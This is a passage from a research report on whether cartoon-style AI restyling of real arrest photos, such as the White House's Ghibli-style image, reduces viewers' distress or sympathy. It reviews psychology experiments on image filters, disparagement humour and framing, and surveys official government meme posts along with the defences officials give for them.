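| Overall blur | 2.054 to 1.518 | 26.09% | 51.3% | 6.54% | 3.002 |
| Partial blur | 2.529 to 1.883 | 25.54% | 60.5% | 96.26% | 3.371 |
| Coloured drawing | 1.603 to 1.315 | 17.96% | 37.6% | 82.24% | 2.439 |

The last column is a fairer comparison because Sarridis and colleagues put the same four additional photographs through all five filters. Participants rated how disturbing each version was, again from 1 to 5. Drawing did best this time, and painting did worse than both kinds of drawing. Participants did not rate the unfiltered photographs in this part, so the ratings can be used to rank the filters, but not to measure how much distress each one removed.

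The results for the overall blur complicate the lost-detail explanation, because they suggest that removing detail can make a picture more disturbing. Only seven of the 107 participants could say what the blurred picture showed, yet on the shared photographs people found the blur more disturbing than any of the three artistic styles. That may be partly because they saw it alongside clearer versions and knew what it was hiding. But one participant complained that some filters "make you imagine whatever you want", and another found a painted picture of an injured person a bit disturbing because it was so unclear.

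The results for the drawing filter are stronger evidence that style can soften a picture even when viewers can tell what it shows. All but three participants could say what the drawing showed. One described a dead man on the floor and worked out from someone's flip-flops that the people standing in front of him were civilians. Participants still reported about 30% less negative feeling than for the original.

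This supports part of the argument about dulled sympathy, but it is a poor basis for a rule against charming pictures of arrests, because the drawing was plain and grey. If plain drawings soften what people feel, a rule based on that effect would cover courtroom sketches as much as the White House cartoon.

### Liking a picture and still feeling bad

A familiar artistic style may also lead people to treat a picture as art. Psychologists have tested that idea separately by changing only what they tell people about the picture. In *Context effects on emotional and aesthetic evaluations of artworks and IAPS pictures*, Gerger, Leder and Kremer (2014) showed people real artworks and standard research photographs with pleasant or unpleasant content, and introduced them as either artworks or press photographs. Participants rated how much joy, anger, disgust, fear, sadness and shame they felt and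 how much they liked each picture, while sensors recorded the muscles used in smiling and frowning.

People felt less joy and smiled less when they thought they were looking at art. The art label had little effect on frowning or on sadness, disgust and the other negative feelings. It made people like unpleasant artworks more, but not unpleasant photographs.

Wagner, Menninghaus and colleagues (2014) studied disgusting images in *Art schema effects on affective experience*. Iosifyan and Wolfe (2025), in *Perceived meaningfulness of semantically noncongruent stimuli*, summarize that work as showing that people experience pictures of repulsive objects more positively when they believe they are looking at art. Stojilović (2023) reviews the same experiment and two later or related ones, and reports that people find photographs with negative content both pleasant and unpleasant, and more pleasant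 as art than as documentary pictures.

The researchers disagree about photographs, but all their results are consistent with viewers liking a picture and still being upset by what it shows. Someone who calls the cartoon beautifully drawn may therefore still care about the woman in it, which weakens one inference critics might draw from such praise. If the label results apply, sadness in particular may persist when a news image is presented as art. However, labeling a picture as art is a much weaker intervention than redrawing it, and the label does not invite viewers to laugh at the person shown.

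### Ghibli style as a safety feature

In *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression*, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) offer readers Ghibli style as protection from upsetting pictures. They built DIY-MOD, a browser extension that alters Reddit posts for individual readers. Readers describe what they want to avoid in their own words. Someone recovering from an eating disorder might ask not to see food. When a matching photograph appears, DIY-MOD can blur it, remove or replace the troubling object, or redraw some or all of the picture in a Cubist, Impressionist, Pointillist or Studio Ghibli style. Google's Gemini 2.0, an image model of the kind at issue here, does the redrawing.

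The designers included Ghibli style because they thought its rounded, whimsical look would lend "even serious scenes a tone of cuteness and warmth", the quality that critics of the White House cartoon complained about. They did not measure whether it had this effect. Fifteen people tried the extension in sessions of about an hour, and twelve of them later compared pairs of altered posts. None of their reported comments was specifically about Ghibli style; they discussed other styles or stylization in general. One participant preferred an Impressionist version of a self-harm picture because it hid the harmful details but kept the context. Another, who wanted to avoid a political conflict, chose a Cubist painting.

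When participants compared pictures, they had an estimated 63% chance of choosing DIY-MOD's top-ranked version over one of its next-best alternatives. This figure measures preference, so it does not show that the chosen version made them feel better, or how any style compares with the untouched photograph.

DIY-MOD also includes a safeguard against the use that critics object to. Before it shows a picture, another model, GPT-4o, scores several altered versions, with instructions to deduct points for styles that might trivialize something sensitive. The designers give Ghibli style applied to war imagery or racial violence as an example of a bad match. They thus regard the style as comforting for one reader's food pictures but potentially offensive for political suffering. During the comparisons, one participant called a stylized picture that the system had rejected as a poor fit "too weird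 to look at".

### Distress and sympathy

Almost all the ratings in these experiments describe how upset or afraid viewers felt, or how hard they found it to keep looking. The argument about dulled sympathy is instead about viewers' concern for the person in the picture, which can differ from their own distress. A paramedic at a crash can feel little distress but great concern for the driver, while a squeamish passer-by may be so distressed that they hurry away.

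Softening a picture could therefore increase or reduce sympathy. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh interviewed people who had left online communities, or stayed offline for months, to avoid the risk of seeing certain pictures. In the later comparisons, one woman chose an Impressionist version of a news photograph of an injured dog because she wanted to keep following the case. A softer picture may keep someone like her involved, but it may also remove the reason to act for someone who would have looked at the photograph anyway and been distressed enough to object. Researchers cannot distinguish these two outcomes if they ask people only how upset they are.

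This is harder still because most of the pictures that Besançon and Sarridis tested showed wounds, surgery or dead bodies. Besançon and colleagues note that the main reaction to surgical pictures now appears to be disgust, which probably evolved to keep people away from infection. Disgust can interfere with sympathy, so a style that reduces it may make the injured person easier to care about. A picture of a weeping woman causes little disgust in the first place. Sarridis and colleagues deliberately left out such pictures, and gave a sorrowful child as an example of something that can distress people but is hard to identify in advance. Mould did test pictures of crying children, but the filter erased their expressions.

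Some older research examines how people respond to drawn characters. Mould and colleagues describe a 2007 brain-imaging experiment in which Mar and others compared live-action film clips with versions that animators had made to look like cartoons. Brain activity linked to seeing someone as an agent was stronger for the live-action people. Besançon and colleagues cite work by McDonnell and others, in which virtual characters seemed less friendly and trustworthy as they became less realistic, but people felt much the same about the most abstract characters as about the realistic ones. Neither result settles how people would feel about a cartoon of a crying woman they know is real.

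Properly testing whether restyling dulls sympathy would therefore require a current model that keeps the tears, and viewers who rate their concern for the woman separately from their own discomfort. Experiments on humour and framing are better suited to testing whether restyled pictures also change how viewers think about deportees in general.

### Why softening can help a moderator and a propagandist

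If a cartoon version of an arrest photograph reduced people's distress by 30%, it would help content moderators and human rights investigators. They already know that the material is serious, and their job is to act on it whether or not it upsets them. Further distress adds little to their judgment and may do them lasting psychological harm.

They also control the filter. Several of Sarridis's participants suggested looking at a stylized version first to prepare themselves for the original, or using one for repeat viewings after seeing the original once. Many stressed that they would still have to inspect the real photograph. Participants rated the partial blur highest for use at work, although they had found it the most disturbing in the direct comparison. They were willing to give up some comfort to keep the rest of the photograph intact.

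By contrast, nobody relies on people who see an official post to investigate the arrest, and their unease may be one of the few things that prompts them to ask whether it was right. The government chooses the style and gains if that unease fades. It can make the original photograph available, as the White House did by quoting its earlier post, but viewers still have not asked for a version that is easier to look at.

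Two findings from the DIY-MOD research show how closely protecting viewers can resemble persuading them. In interviews before the system was built, a vegan participant said that meat advertisements distressed her. A well-done burger covered in sauce upset her less because "my brain is more able to disassociate from that", even though she knew it was an animal. The presentation gave her some relief without misleading her, but it would also suit a company that wanted people not to think about the animal. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh later compared altered posts and concluded that alterations worked best when they gave people enough closure to stop thinking about the subject. A reader with a phobia needs that closure, but a government may also want it so that people don't argue about an arrest.

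A developer that treats softening itself as the harm would therefore also take it away from people who need it. It matters more whether viewers chose the softer version, whether they can return to the original, and whether their reaction is meant to influence a public decision. DIY-MOD's design settles these questions, since readers set their own filters, see a badge on every altered post and can click through to the original. A developer could reasonably allow Ghibli-style softening of a distressing photograph in a tool like that, even if it blocked its general image model from making the same picture for publication.

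## Experiments on humour, framing and attitudes to the people shown

Someone who finds a drawing of an arrest less upsetting than the photograph may still hold the same opinion of the arrest. Psychologists look for framing effects to find out whether presentation changes opinions as well as feelings. A framing effect occurs when presenting the same facts differently changes people's judgement. For example, patients tend to think better of an operation when a surgeon says 90 in 100 people survive it than when the surgeon says 10 in 100 die.

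Unlike those two statements, which are logically equivalent, a photograph and a cartoon of the same arrest never convey quite the same information. The cartoon drops some details and may add others, such as a flag, so an experimenter would have to check that viewers were reacting to the style and not to a changed fact. No published experiment appears to have compared a photograph of an arrest with a restyled version of it. The nearest evidence comes from research on jokes that belittle a group, comedy that makes a political point, and photographs of refugees.

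### Jokes as permission

Disparagement humour amuses by belittling a person or group. In *Social Consequences of Disparagement Humor*, Ford and Ferguson (2004) proposed that it affects behaviour without changing anyone's mind. Under their prejudiced norm theory, people who hear such a joke stop assessing its content critically. If they go along with it, they assume that belittling the group is acceptable in that setting. Those who already dislike the group then let that looser standard guide what they say and do. In The Conversation's *Q: Why did the woman cross the road?*, Ford compares social norms to a rubber band around acceptable behaviour and says that sexist jokes stretch it.

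A 2015 review, *Disparagement humor and prejudice*, concluded that jokes disparaging a group do not seem to create dislike of that group. If that is right, the White House cartoon would not turn a neutral viewer against immigrants, but it could make an already hostile viewer more willing to act on that hostility.

Ford and colleagues tested the theory in two experiments published in 2008. In the first, as UPI (2007) described it, men imagined that they belonged to a work group, read sexist jokes, comparable sexist statements without humour, or neutral jokes, and then said how much they would give to a women's organization. Hostility to women predicted how much they would give only among men who had read the sexist jokes, according to the abstract reprinted by Discover's *NCBI ROFL*. Since the serious statements had no such effect, sexist content alone could not explain the result. In the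 second experiment, men watched comedy skits and then decided on funding cuts for student organizations. Men hostile to women cut the women's organization's funding more if the skits had been sexist.

*Sexist Humor and Willingness to Discrimination against Women* (Fitzgerald, 2006), a master's thesis that Ford supervised, used the same donation design and added two comparisons. Hostility to women did not predict gifts to a men's organization. After sexist jokes, hostility to women reduced gifts to a women's shelter more than gifts to an individual woman from the shelter. If the same holds for deportees, a joke about Virginia Basora-Gonzalez would change how viewers treat immigrants in general more than how they treat her.

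### A failed replication and other weak results

In 2013 Thomae and Viki reported that sexist jokes made men who were hostile to women more willing, by their own account, to commit rape in a hypothetical situation. *Sexist jokes don't appear to increase rape proclivity among men* (McLatchie and Thomae, 2023) describes two preregistered repeats of that experiment, neither of which reproduced the finding. The final samples were 268 and 262 men, compared with 107 participants in the original. Each man read five jokes, either four or one of them sexist, and then said whether he would have behaved like the man in each of five date-rape scenarios.

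The theory predicts a positive interaction, meaning that sexist jokes should raise the score more for more hostile men. The original experiment found an interaction of 0.09, but the two replications found negative interactions of −0.12 and −0.04. Across all three experiments, the Bayes factor was 0.04, so the data were about 25 times more likely if the predicted interaction did not exist than if it did.

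This does not refute the donation experiments, because willingness to commit rape is a far more extreme outcome than a smaller donation. Participants in the replications rated even the neutral jokes as fairly sexist, which narrowed the contrast between the two conditions. But the original result came from a small sample and was barely significant. Developers should be wary of basing a rule on similar experiments until someone has repeated them on a larger scale.

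A more recent test also provides little support for the theory. In *Scrutinizing sexism in comedy under the lens of social identity threat*, Weber, Klingelhoefer and colleagues (2025) showed 384 people a clip of just over a minute by the comedian Anthony Jeselnik that was either sexist or about equally offensive on another subject. The sexist clip made almost no difference to benevolent sexism, the patronizing belief that women need men's protection. Weber's team did not measure open hostility to women, and did not treat the result as strong evidence against the theory.

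They did find a small effect on women themselves. After the sexist clip, women were about 0.37 standard deviations less interested than men in leading a group task, while the other clip produced no such gap. Immigrants also see official jokes about arrests, and might draw conclusions from them about their own place in the country. A survey of other people's sympathy would not measure this.

Experiments with memes are closer to the White House post, and their results are mixed. Zhang (2025), in *When everyone is laughing at anti-Asian meme*, found that disparaging memes made people more accepting of prejudice against Asian minorities and more likely to share such content. Acceptance rose more among people who already disliked these minorities. The memes did not significantly change support for the minorities, but approving comments from other users reduced it compared with disapproving ones.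 The replies under an official post may therefore matter more than the picture.

*When Memes Are Mean* reports an experiment in which White participants commented on a meme that mocked Asians. Those who were more comfortable with stereotypes found the meme more acceptable, especially when the researchers presented it as humorous. *Subtle cues, major shifts* reports an eye-tracking experiment in which Schmid found that derogatory humour on social media attracted at least as much attention as open hostility and made people more accepting of it.

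### A dealer or an immigrant?

The target's social position also matters. McLatchie and Thomae summarize experiments in which jokes about Muslims made prejudice against them more acceptable, while jokes about terrorists had no comparable effect. Mendiburo-Seguel and Ford (2019), in *The effect of disparagement humor on the acceptability of prejudice*, found a similar pattern in Santiago, Chile, where residents regarded prejudice against politicians as completely acceptable but prejudice against gay men as something society was coming to reject. Jokes about gay men made prejudice against them more acceptable. The proposed explanation is that a joke can do little to make prejudice more acceptable when people already feel free to despise the target.

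The predicted effect of the White House cartoon therefore depends on whom viewers think they are laughing at. Officials defended it as a picture of a convicted fentanyl dealer. Most people already feel free to dislike drug dealers, so viewers who see her that way should react much as the participants did to jokes about terrorists. Other viewers see a weeping immigrant, and whether it is acceptable to dislike immigrants is much more contested. The theory predicts a larger effect on these viewers if they are already hostile to immigrants. The officials' defence thus implies that the joke is less dangerous, but only if viewers accept that description of her and do not extend the joke to other deportees.

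### Comedy that persuades later

People often dismiss a joke as only a joke, and Nabi, Moyer-Gusé and Byrne (2007) tested whether this keeps it harmless over time. They first gave 212 undergraduates one of four monologues by the political comedian Bill Maher. Students who found a monologue funnier generally liked Maher more, followed the text more closely and argued with it less, but were also more inclined to discount its message. Another 204 students read either a funnier or a less funny version of a text based on Chris Rock's comedy, with or without Rock's name on it.

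The comic version was no more persuasive than the serious one at first, but its influence had grown a week later. This delayed increase is called a sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people remember what they heard but forget why they discounted it.

Someone who dismisses the White House cartoon as trolling might similarly be left with a vague sense that the people being deported are drug dealers. But Maher's and Rock's routines express opinions that an audience could later adopt, while the cartoon makes no argument of its own. Any sleeper effect may come from the caption or the earlier post about her conviction, and have little to do with the drawing.

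### One person or a crowd

Research on refugees gives the best evidence that a choice of picture can affect political opinions without a joke or a false claim. During the Syrian refugee crisis, Western news media mostly published photographs of refugees in large, anonymous groups. *When the lens is too wide* (Azevedo, De Beukelaer and colleagues, 2021) compared such photographs with pictures of small groups in ten studies, with 3,951 European participants in total. On an indirect measure, people who had seen large groups were more likely to regard refugees as less than fully human. They also supported fewer policies that help refugees and more that work against them, and preferred political leaders whose faces looked more dominant and less trustworthy.

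Differences in pity helped explain the preference for such leaders, which supports the idea that a picture can influence politics by changing how much viewers feel for the people in it. But the photographs in these studies showed different scenes, whereas a restyled arrest shows the same woman as the original.

The best-known picture from that crisis showed one child, Alan Kurdi, a Syrian toddler who drowned in September 2015. Newspapers around the world printed the photograph of his body on a Turkish beach. Paul Slovic, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, and colleagues (2017) studied the public response. The number of daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross campaign for Syrian refugees rose more than a hundredfold, as Pacific Standard's *A War, a Boy on a Beach* reports. Google searches for "Syria" and "refugees" rose about tenfold to a September peak after the photograph appeared,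 then fell substantially by the end of the month. Even so, Slovic and colleagues concluded that such a photograph may produce some lasting commitment, according to Alabama Public Radio (2017).

This was a comparison of behaviour before and after an event, so other news about refugees in the same weeks may have contributed. The two sets of results still complicate the case against the cartoon, because it shows one recognizable woman in tears, and such pictures tend to increase concern. But the original photographs also show one woman, so it is still unclear whether drawing her makes her seem less of a person.

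### From these experiments to an official cartoon

Critics who want to use this research against the White House cartoon would have to make an argument like this:

1. Viewers treat the cartoon as a joke and stop assessing the arrest seriously.
2. Because a government published it, they infer that contempt for deportees is acceptable.
3. Viewers who already dislike immigrants express or act on that dislike more freely.
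4. They then support harsher treatment of detainees, or object to it less.
5. The change lasts, or further posts renew it.
6. The cartoon has this effect because of its style, and the photograph with the same caption would have done less.

The meme experiments give some evidence that jokes make contempt more acceptable, but the jokes studied did not come from governments. An official source might give a joke more authority, or viewers might discount it because they already know the government's position. The evidence that accepting prejudice leads people to support a policy is weaker. Ford's participants cut a women's organization's budget, but Zhang's memes did not change support for Asian minorities.

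Researchers also know little about how much enjoyment contributes. Only five of the 34 experiments reviewed in *The Effects of Humor in the Media* (2026) measured amusement or another positive emotion after people saw the material.

The claim about style has the weakest support. The humour experiments changed the words, the clip or the meme, but none redrew the same scene in another style. Researchers who did redraw scenes found that doing so reduced distress, but they did not ask about politics. A developer can therefore cite some evidence against official jokes about detainees, but no evidence that restyling a photograph changes what viewers want done to the people shown.

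Recent experiments on AI pictures do not fill this gap. *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (Guo, 2025) found that people were more likely to believe false headlines when realistic AI images seemed to prove them. That is a reason to worry about altered photographs, not obvious cartoons. ZeMKI, a media research centre in Bremen, tested AI pictures in political advertisements on about 1,000 German internet users, but the advertisements were for parties competing in an election.

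PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* describes five experiments with more than 1,500 people. In the first, researchers showed visitors to two museums AI-made paintings of suffering people, such as miners and disaster survivors, and varied what they told them about who had made the paintings. People felt less empathy if they thought AI had made them. The widespread belief that ChatGPT drew the White House cartoon may therefore have reduced sympathy for Basora-Gonzalez, regardless of the cartoon's style.

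### When mockery helps the target

Mockery can also backfire. *‘That's not funny!’ Standing up against disparaging humor* (Thomas, McGarty and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 95, 213 and 220 participants, on how anger and amusement affect bystanders' willingness to confront disparaging jokes. An official cartoon that amuses some viewers may similarly give others a reason to object.

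A media intervention called Mean Tweets used insults to improve attitudes towards Muslims. It was named after a talk-show segment in which people read aloud nasty things that strangers have posted about them. *Exploring Different Psychological Processes in a Media Intervention* reports that it made people less inclined to dehumanize Muslims and slightly less supportive of anti-Muslim policies, but both effects had subsided a month later. A preregistered repeat with 677 people again reduced dehumanization but not support for the policies, and the researchers found that participants had discounted the intended message. Campaigners against prejudice, like propagandists, therefore can't count on humour to change people's views on policy.

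Polling suggests that the US government's immigration memes are unpopular, though it cannot show what effect they had. For YouGov's *How Americans feel about Department of Homeland Security social media posts*, 1,122 adults rated ten of the department's immigration posts in January 2026. More people disapproved than approved of each post. A post showing alligators in ICE caps had a net approval of −29, and one with a weightlifting skeleton that boasted of turning ICE funding into mass deportations had −34. A picture of Uncle Sam captioned "AMERICA NEEDS YOU" had −1, and a post showing a Thanksgiving meal had −4.

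On average, the grim jokes therefore did worse than the warm or patriotic pictures, the opposite of what we would expect if humour made deportation easier to accept. But net approval ranged from +20 to +58 among Republicans and from −64 to −88 among Democrats, so the same post might harden some viewers and anger others. People can also dislike a post as undignified without caring more about the people it mocks.

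Over roughly the same period, the share of Americans with a favourable view of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers fell from 39% in September 2025 to 33% in February 2026, according to the polling organization PRRI (2026). It fell among Republicans, independents and Democrats. The posts may have contributed, but so may the arrests themselves and the news coverage of them.

### An experiment that could settle the question

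Researchers could test the claim about style by showing people the same arrest as a photograph, a plain drawing or a charming cartoon. They would tell half the viewers of each version that an immigration agency had published it, and the other half that a newspaper had. All six groups would get the same caption and information about whether AI was involved. The drawings would have to keep the woman's tears and posture without adding flags or anything else.

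Participants would report their views on immigration some time beforehand, because prejudiced norm theory predicts an effect mainly on people who are already hostile. After seeing the picture, they would separately rate their concern for the woman, their own distress and their amusement. They would then say whether they supported policies such as longer detention or publishing detainees' pictures, and decide how much of a small payment to give to a legal aid charity. A second survey a week later would test for a sleeper effect.

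The experiment would need many more people than most of those described above. To find out whether the cartoon has a different effect when an agency publishes it, researchers must compare two differences: cartoon against photograph from the agency, and cartoon against photograph from the newspaper. Suppose they want an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations between those differences, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people in each group is then

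4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 784

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for that significance level and that chance of detection. Six groups would require 4,704 people, about twelve times as many as Weber's experiment. This is ambitious but not unrealistic. *Refugee Characteristics and Public Attitudes* describes a survey in Italy that showed 2,000 people pictures of hypothetical refugees with randomly varied characteristics. Women consistently received more support, so the arrest experiment should be repeated with a man.

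| Result | What it would mean for a rule on restyling |
|---|---|
| The cartoon lowers concern and raises support for harsh policies only when the agency publishes it | Good evidence for a rule about official use |
| It does so whoever publishes it | The style is the problem, and a rule about governments alone would be too narrow |
| The plain drawing has the same effect as the cartoon | Charm is not to blame, and the objection would cover courtroom sketches too |
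| The cartoon lowers distress but changes neither concern nor policy support | Softer feelings would not be a reason to refuse |
| The cartoon raises concern for the woman | The argument about dulled sympathy fails, though mocking her may still wrong her |

Showing thousands of people a real detainee's distress would repeat the exposure that critics object to, so researchers would probably have to photograph actors, let participants believe the arrest was real and tell them the truth afterwards. Researchers also could not learn from a single viewing whether years of official jokes make force seem normal. To test that, they would have to show participants a series of posts over several months, and ideally include immigration officers.

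## What governments have published, and what studies of it show

The Basora-Gonzalez cartoon was one of many official pictures and videos that have made entertainment out of arrests, deportations or war. Press offices made some by restyling a real scene and others by altering a photograph or inventing an event. Several posts needed no image model. A developer's rule against restyling would therefore not cover most of this material.

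### Few official posts restyle a real arrest

Two of the harshest posts consist of real footage, which a video editor can turn into such posts without AI. One is the White House's February 2025 video of shackled deportees, presented as "ASMR", quiet sounds that people play to relax. The other is a video of arrests that ICE set to Michael Jackson's "Thriller" on Halloween 2026, according to La Nación's *Gobierno de Donald Trump celebra Halloween con videos de arrestos de migrantes*. The Pentagon published images of missiles and troops, also for Halloween. AFP described the day's videos as violent and said they celebrated the arrest of migrants and the deaths of foreign "enemies" (*Gobierno de Trump celebra Halloween con imágenes de migrantes arrestados*, 2026).

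The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, has hired videographers, deployed drones and produced news-style segments, according to Mediaite's *Trump White House Defends Misleading DHS Propaganda Because They Are ‘Banger Memes’*, which summarizes a Washington Post investigation. Immigration arrests used to be only a fraction of the work of ICE's video producers, an official said in the version of the investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). ICE's average daily arrests had since risen from about 300 to more than 800, so the producers had far more to film.

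On 30 March 2025, three days after the White House published its cartoon, Israel's army posted four Ghibli-style pictures made with an image model, with the caption "We thought we'd also hop on the Ghibli trend". Middle East Eye's *Studio Ghibli* describes infantry soldiers at an army post, a sailor at anti-aircraft guns, soldiers in an F-15 and a warship. The army may have restyled photographs or invented the scenes, but nobody in them is being hurt or held. Thousands of people replied, and many accused the army of prettifying itself while it faced allegations of war crimes and genocide in international courts.

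They objected to what the pictures left out. A developer that refused requests for that reason would also have to refuse charming pictures of soldiers from any army accused of crimes, and would soon have to judge recruitment posters too.

The closest match to the arrest cartoon dates from September 2025. It shows Cristian Soto-Galeano, a Guatemalan with dwarfism whom ICE detained and deported, in the style of Labubu dolls, small, grinning toy monsters. *White House Uses AI-Generated Image to Mock Detained Migrant, Sparking Outrage*, an entry in the OECD's log of AI incidents, attributes the picture to the White House and calls it AI-generated. AI also wrote the entry's summary, so both claims need better support. If they are right, the White House posted an AI-generated image that mocked a real detainee's body. A developer would hardly need a new harm category to refuse to make such an image,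 since mocking a named person's disability is harassment.

In January 2026 the White House posted a Pixar-style AI meme aimed at Somalis after claims of fraud at daycare centres in Minnesota, according to a press report cited in *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026). Waldron's argument about dignity applies better to this meme than to the arrest cartoon, because the meme targeted an ethnic group. But there is no sign that anyone restyled a picture of a real arrest to make it.

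Two posts from August 2026 borrowed well-known characters. *Trump White House Uses Spider-Man Imagery To Promote ICE Deportations* (Johnson, 2026) describes the first, which opened on Spider-Man's hand shooting a web and moved to detainees covered in webbing, with the words "Your friendly neighborhood ICE agents". Some of the anger was about ownership, as with the Ghibli cartoon, and Euronews' *'Disney need to sue'* (2026) takes its title from one such reaction. The other post, on 24 August, put five immigrants on the bus from the children's series *The Magic School Bus* and renamed it "The Magic Deportation Bus". The Jerusalem Post's *White House uses 'Magic School Bus' imagery in post boasting ICE deportations* calls that picture photoshopped, which may or may not mean it was made with AI. It is also unclear whether either post showed real people.

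On Halloween 2026, Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins posted a photograph of a real man, who is Black and holding what looks like a burning banknote, set inside fake costume packaging labelled "SNAP FRAUDSTER", after the federal food assistance programme. Associated Press' *Trump admin. social media ahead of election criticized for being inflammatory* (2026) traced the photograph to the Instagram account of Mercedes Reshard New, whom prosecutors accuse of extracting about $4 million from the programme. New was in custody awaiting trial when Rollins posted it. The packaging read "this one comes with a prison sentence", though no court had imposed one. An image model or a graphic designer could have made the packaging. Two days earlier, the White House had posted a pumpkin carved with a sombrero, which shows no real person.

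AI videos of a Lego-style Donald Trump drew millions of views during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, which began in February 2026. One of them, "Khamenei again", shows Trump gambling in a casino, drifting above sunken American ships and sinking into the Epstein files, to a rap track that taunts him. New Lines' *Slopaganda Comes of Age* says that the makers include private individuals as well as groups sympathetic to the Iranian government. Without evidence that a state body published the videos, this report does not count them as official propaganda.

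Iranian embassies, however, published AI material of their own. Alpert (2026), in *AI propaganda memes are the unexpected frontline of Trump's war with Iran*, describes two examples. On 15 April the embassy in Tajikistan posted a picture of Jesus punching Trump into hell, a reworking of an AI image that had shown Trump as a Christ-like healer. The embassy in South Africa had posted a dramatic video of the real bombing of a school in Minab, with invented scenes of the children and the pilots. The video used dead children to win support for a government, but it did so by appealing to viewers' grief. A rule against official pictures of real suffering would block it unless the rule applied only to pictures that make light of the suffering.

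| Date | Post | Publisher | How it was made | AI? | Does it show a real person under coercion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Shackled deportees as "ASMR" | White House | Real footage, presented as soothing | Not needed | Yes |
| March 2025 | Ghibli-style soldiers | Israeli army | Restyled or invented | Yes | No |
| September 2025 | Soto-Galeano as a doll | White House, on weak evidence | Probably restyled | Probably | A real detainee |
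| January 2026 | Pixar-style meme about Somalis | White House | Apparently invented | Yes | Apparently not |
| January 2026 | Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears | White House | Altered | Very probably | Yes |
| 2026 | Lego-style Trump | Sympathizers with Iran | Invented | Yes | No |
| April 2026 | Jesus punching Trump | Iranian embassy | Invented | Yes | No |
| August 2026 | Detainees in Spider-Man's web | White House | Unclear | Unknown | Unclear |
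| August 2026 | "Magic Deportation Bus" | White House | Invented, from a cartoon | Unknown | Unclear |
| October 2026 | Arrests set to "Thriller" | ICE | Real footage, with music | Not needed | Yes |
| October 2026 | New as a Halloween costume | Agriculture Secretary | Real photograph in a fake package | Unknown | In custody, but photographed earlier |

The table is a selection of posts that attracted press coverage, so it can't show how common each method is. Only the Soto-Galeano picture, and possibly the Spider-Man post, closely resembles the Basora-Gonzalez cartoon. If developers had refused every request since early 2025 to restyle an arrest, most of these posts could still have appeared.

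### The tears added to Nekima Levy Armstrong's face

Federal agents arrested Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer and former president of the Minneapolis NAACP, on 22 January 2026. She had helped lead a protest during a Sunday service at a St Paul church where an ICE officer apparently serves as a pastor. Kristi Noem, then Homeland Security Secretary, said the charge came under a law against intimidating people exercising a constitutional right. The activists said their protest was peaceful.

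That morning Noem posted a photograph of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong's expression is neutral. About half an hour later the White House posted what appears to be the same photograph, except that she looks distressed and has tears running down her face. The caption called her "a far-left agitator", and Vice President JD Vance reposted the picture. CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* showed the two versions side by side. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at Berkeley, told CBS that someone had probably used AI, though the method was unclear. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* described the altered picture as highly realistic, with no watermark or label, so viewers could spot the change only by comparing it with the original.

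CBS News asked the White House press office whether the photograph had been altered. The office replied with a link to a post by Kaelan Dorr, who had also defended the Basora-Gonzalez cartoon. Dorr called the picture a meme, accused critics of defending "perpetrators of heinous crimes" and wrote: "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue."

Dorr had said much the same about the cartoon ten months earlier. The woman in the cartoon had been convicted and really had cried, whereas Levy Armstrong had not cried and had not been tried on the charge.

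Unlike the cartoon, the alteration gave viewers a false account of how a real woman had behaved. Her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, called it a huge insult and said it prejudiced potential jurors. The insult is clear enough, but the effect on a trial is harder to judge. Whether she wept has no bearing on whether she intimidated worshippers, and the caption may prejudice jurors more than the added tears.

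It also cast doubt on the government's other photographs. A White House spokesperson told NOTUS that the pictures of detainees Trump had recently shown to reporters "were not digitally altered". That assurance would have been unnecessary if the White House had published only obvious cartoons. Michael Spikes, who studies news literacy at Northwestern University, said in *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’* (Huamani, 2026) that people should be able to rely on a government for accurate information.

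The alteration could mislead some viewers while others enjoyed it as a joke. Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant who generally praised the White House's social media work, told Huamani that people who spend their lives online would instantly recognize the picture as a meme. He said grandparents might not, but would ask their families about it because it looked real. Henry was explaining why the picture spreads, but he was also admitting, in effect, that some people will take it for a genuine photograph.

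All three problems come from deception, so a developer with a rule against deceptive pictures of real people can refuse this request without a theory of aestheticizing. Correcting the record would also do some good here, though not with the cartoon. But journalists could do that easily only because Noem had posted the original first.

Without the deception, the Levy Armstrong picture would still be close to the Basora-Gonzalez case, in which a government showed an arrested woman's tears to an audience it expected to enjoy them. The White House changed only Levy Armstrong's expression, which suggests that it wanted to show her crying. If deception were the only thing wrong with the picture, it would have been fine if she had really cried.

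### How officials defend the posts

The usual defence of these posts is that they are memes and people should treat them as memes. NPR (2025) found that the administration had marked six months in office with a post that read "The deportations will continue. The memes will continue." When NPR asked for comment, the White House spokesperson Abigail Jackson wrote that the White House "consistently posts banger memes", slang for very good ones, and mocked the broadcaster. In these statements, the White House made clear that it won't stop but gave critics no argument to answer.

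The spokesperson who wrote to NOTUS said the account uses memes "to effectively communicate our message". The memes may do that, but officials offered no evidence that they do.

A more substantial defence is that the arrests protect the public. The "Magic Deportation Bus" post linked to a Fox News report on ICE operations in Virginia and Maryland, which gave readers information for judging the policy. ICE sources told Fox that officers had arrested 1,328 people in the first two weeks of August. Almost 400 of them had criminal convictions or pending charges, including for attempted murder, rape and kidnapping. Markwayne Mullin, by then Homeland Security Secretary, said that officers were removing "dangerous illegal aliens".

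If those numbers are right, about 30% of the people arrested had a conviction or a pending charge, so the defence that ICE is catching dangerous people applies to only a minority of the arrests that the bus joke celebrated. This matters because jokes about criminals seem to have different effects from jokes about immigrants, and a cartoon bus full of deportees does not separate the two groups.

### Why makers leave the AI obvious

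Press officers rarely explain how they choose a style, but some people in similar jobs have. Daepp and colleagues recorded 64 hours of interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India around the time of the 2024 elections there. The 35 participants in Taiwan were mostly fact-checkers, researchers, journalists and officials who try to counter manipulation. The 37 in India also included people who make political content, such as consultants, influencers and advertisers. The researchers recruited people through experts and referrals from participants, and the lead researcher coded all the interviews by theme.

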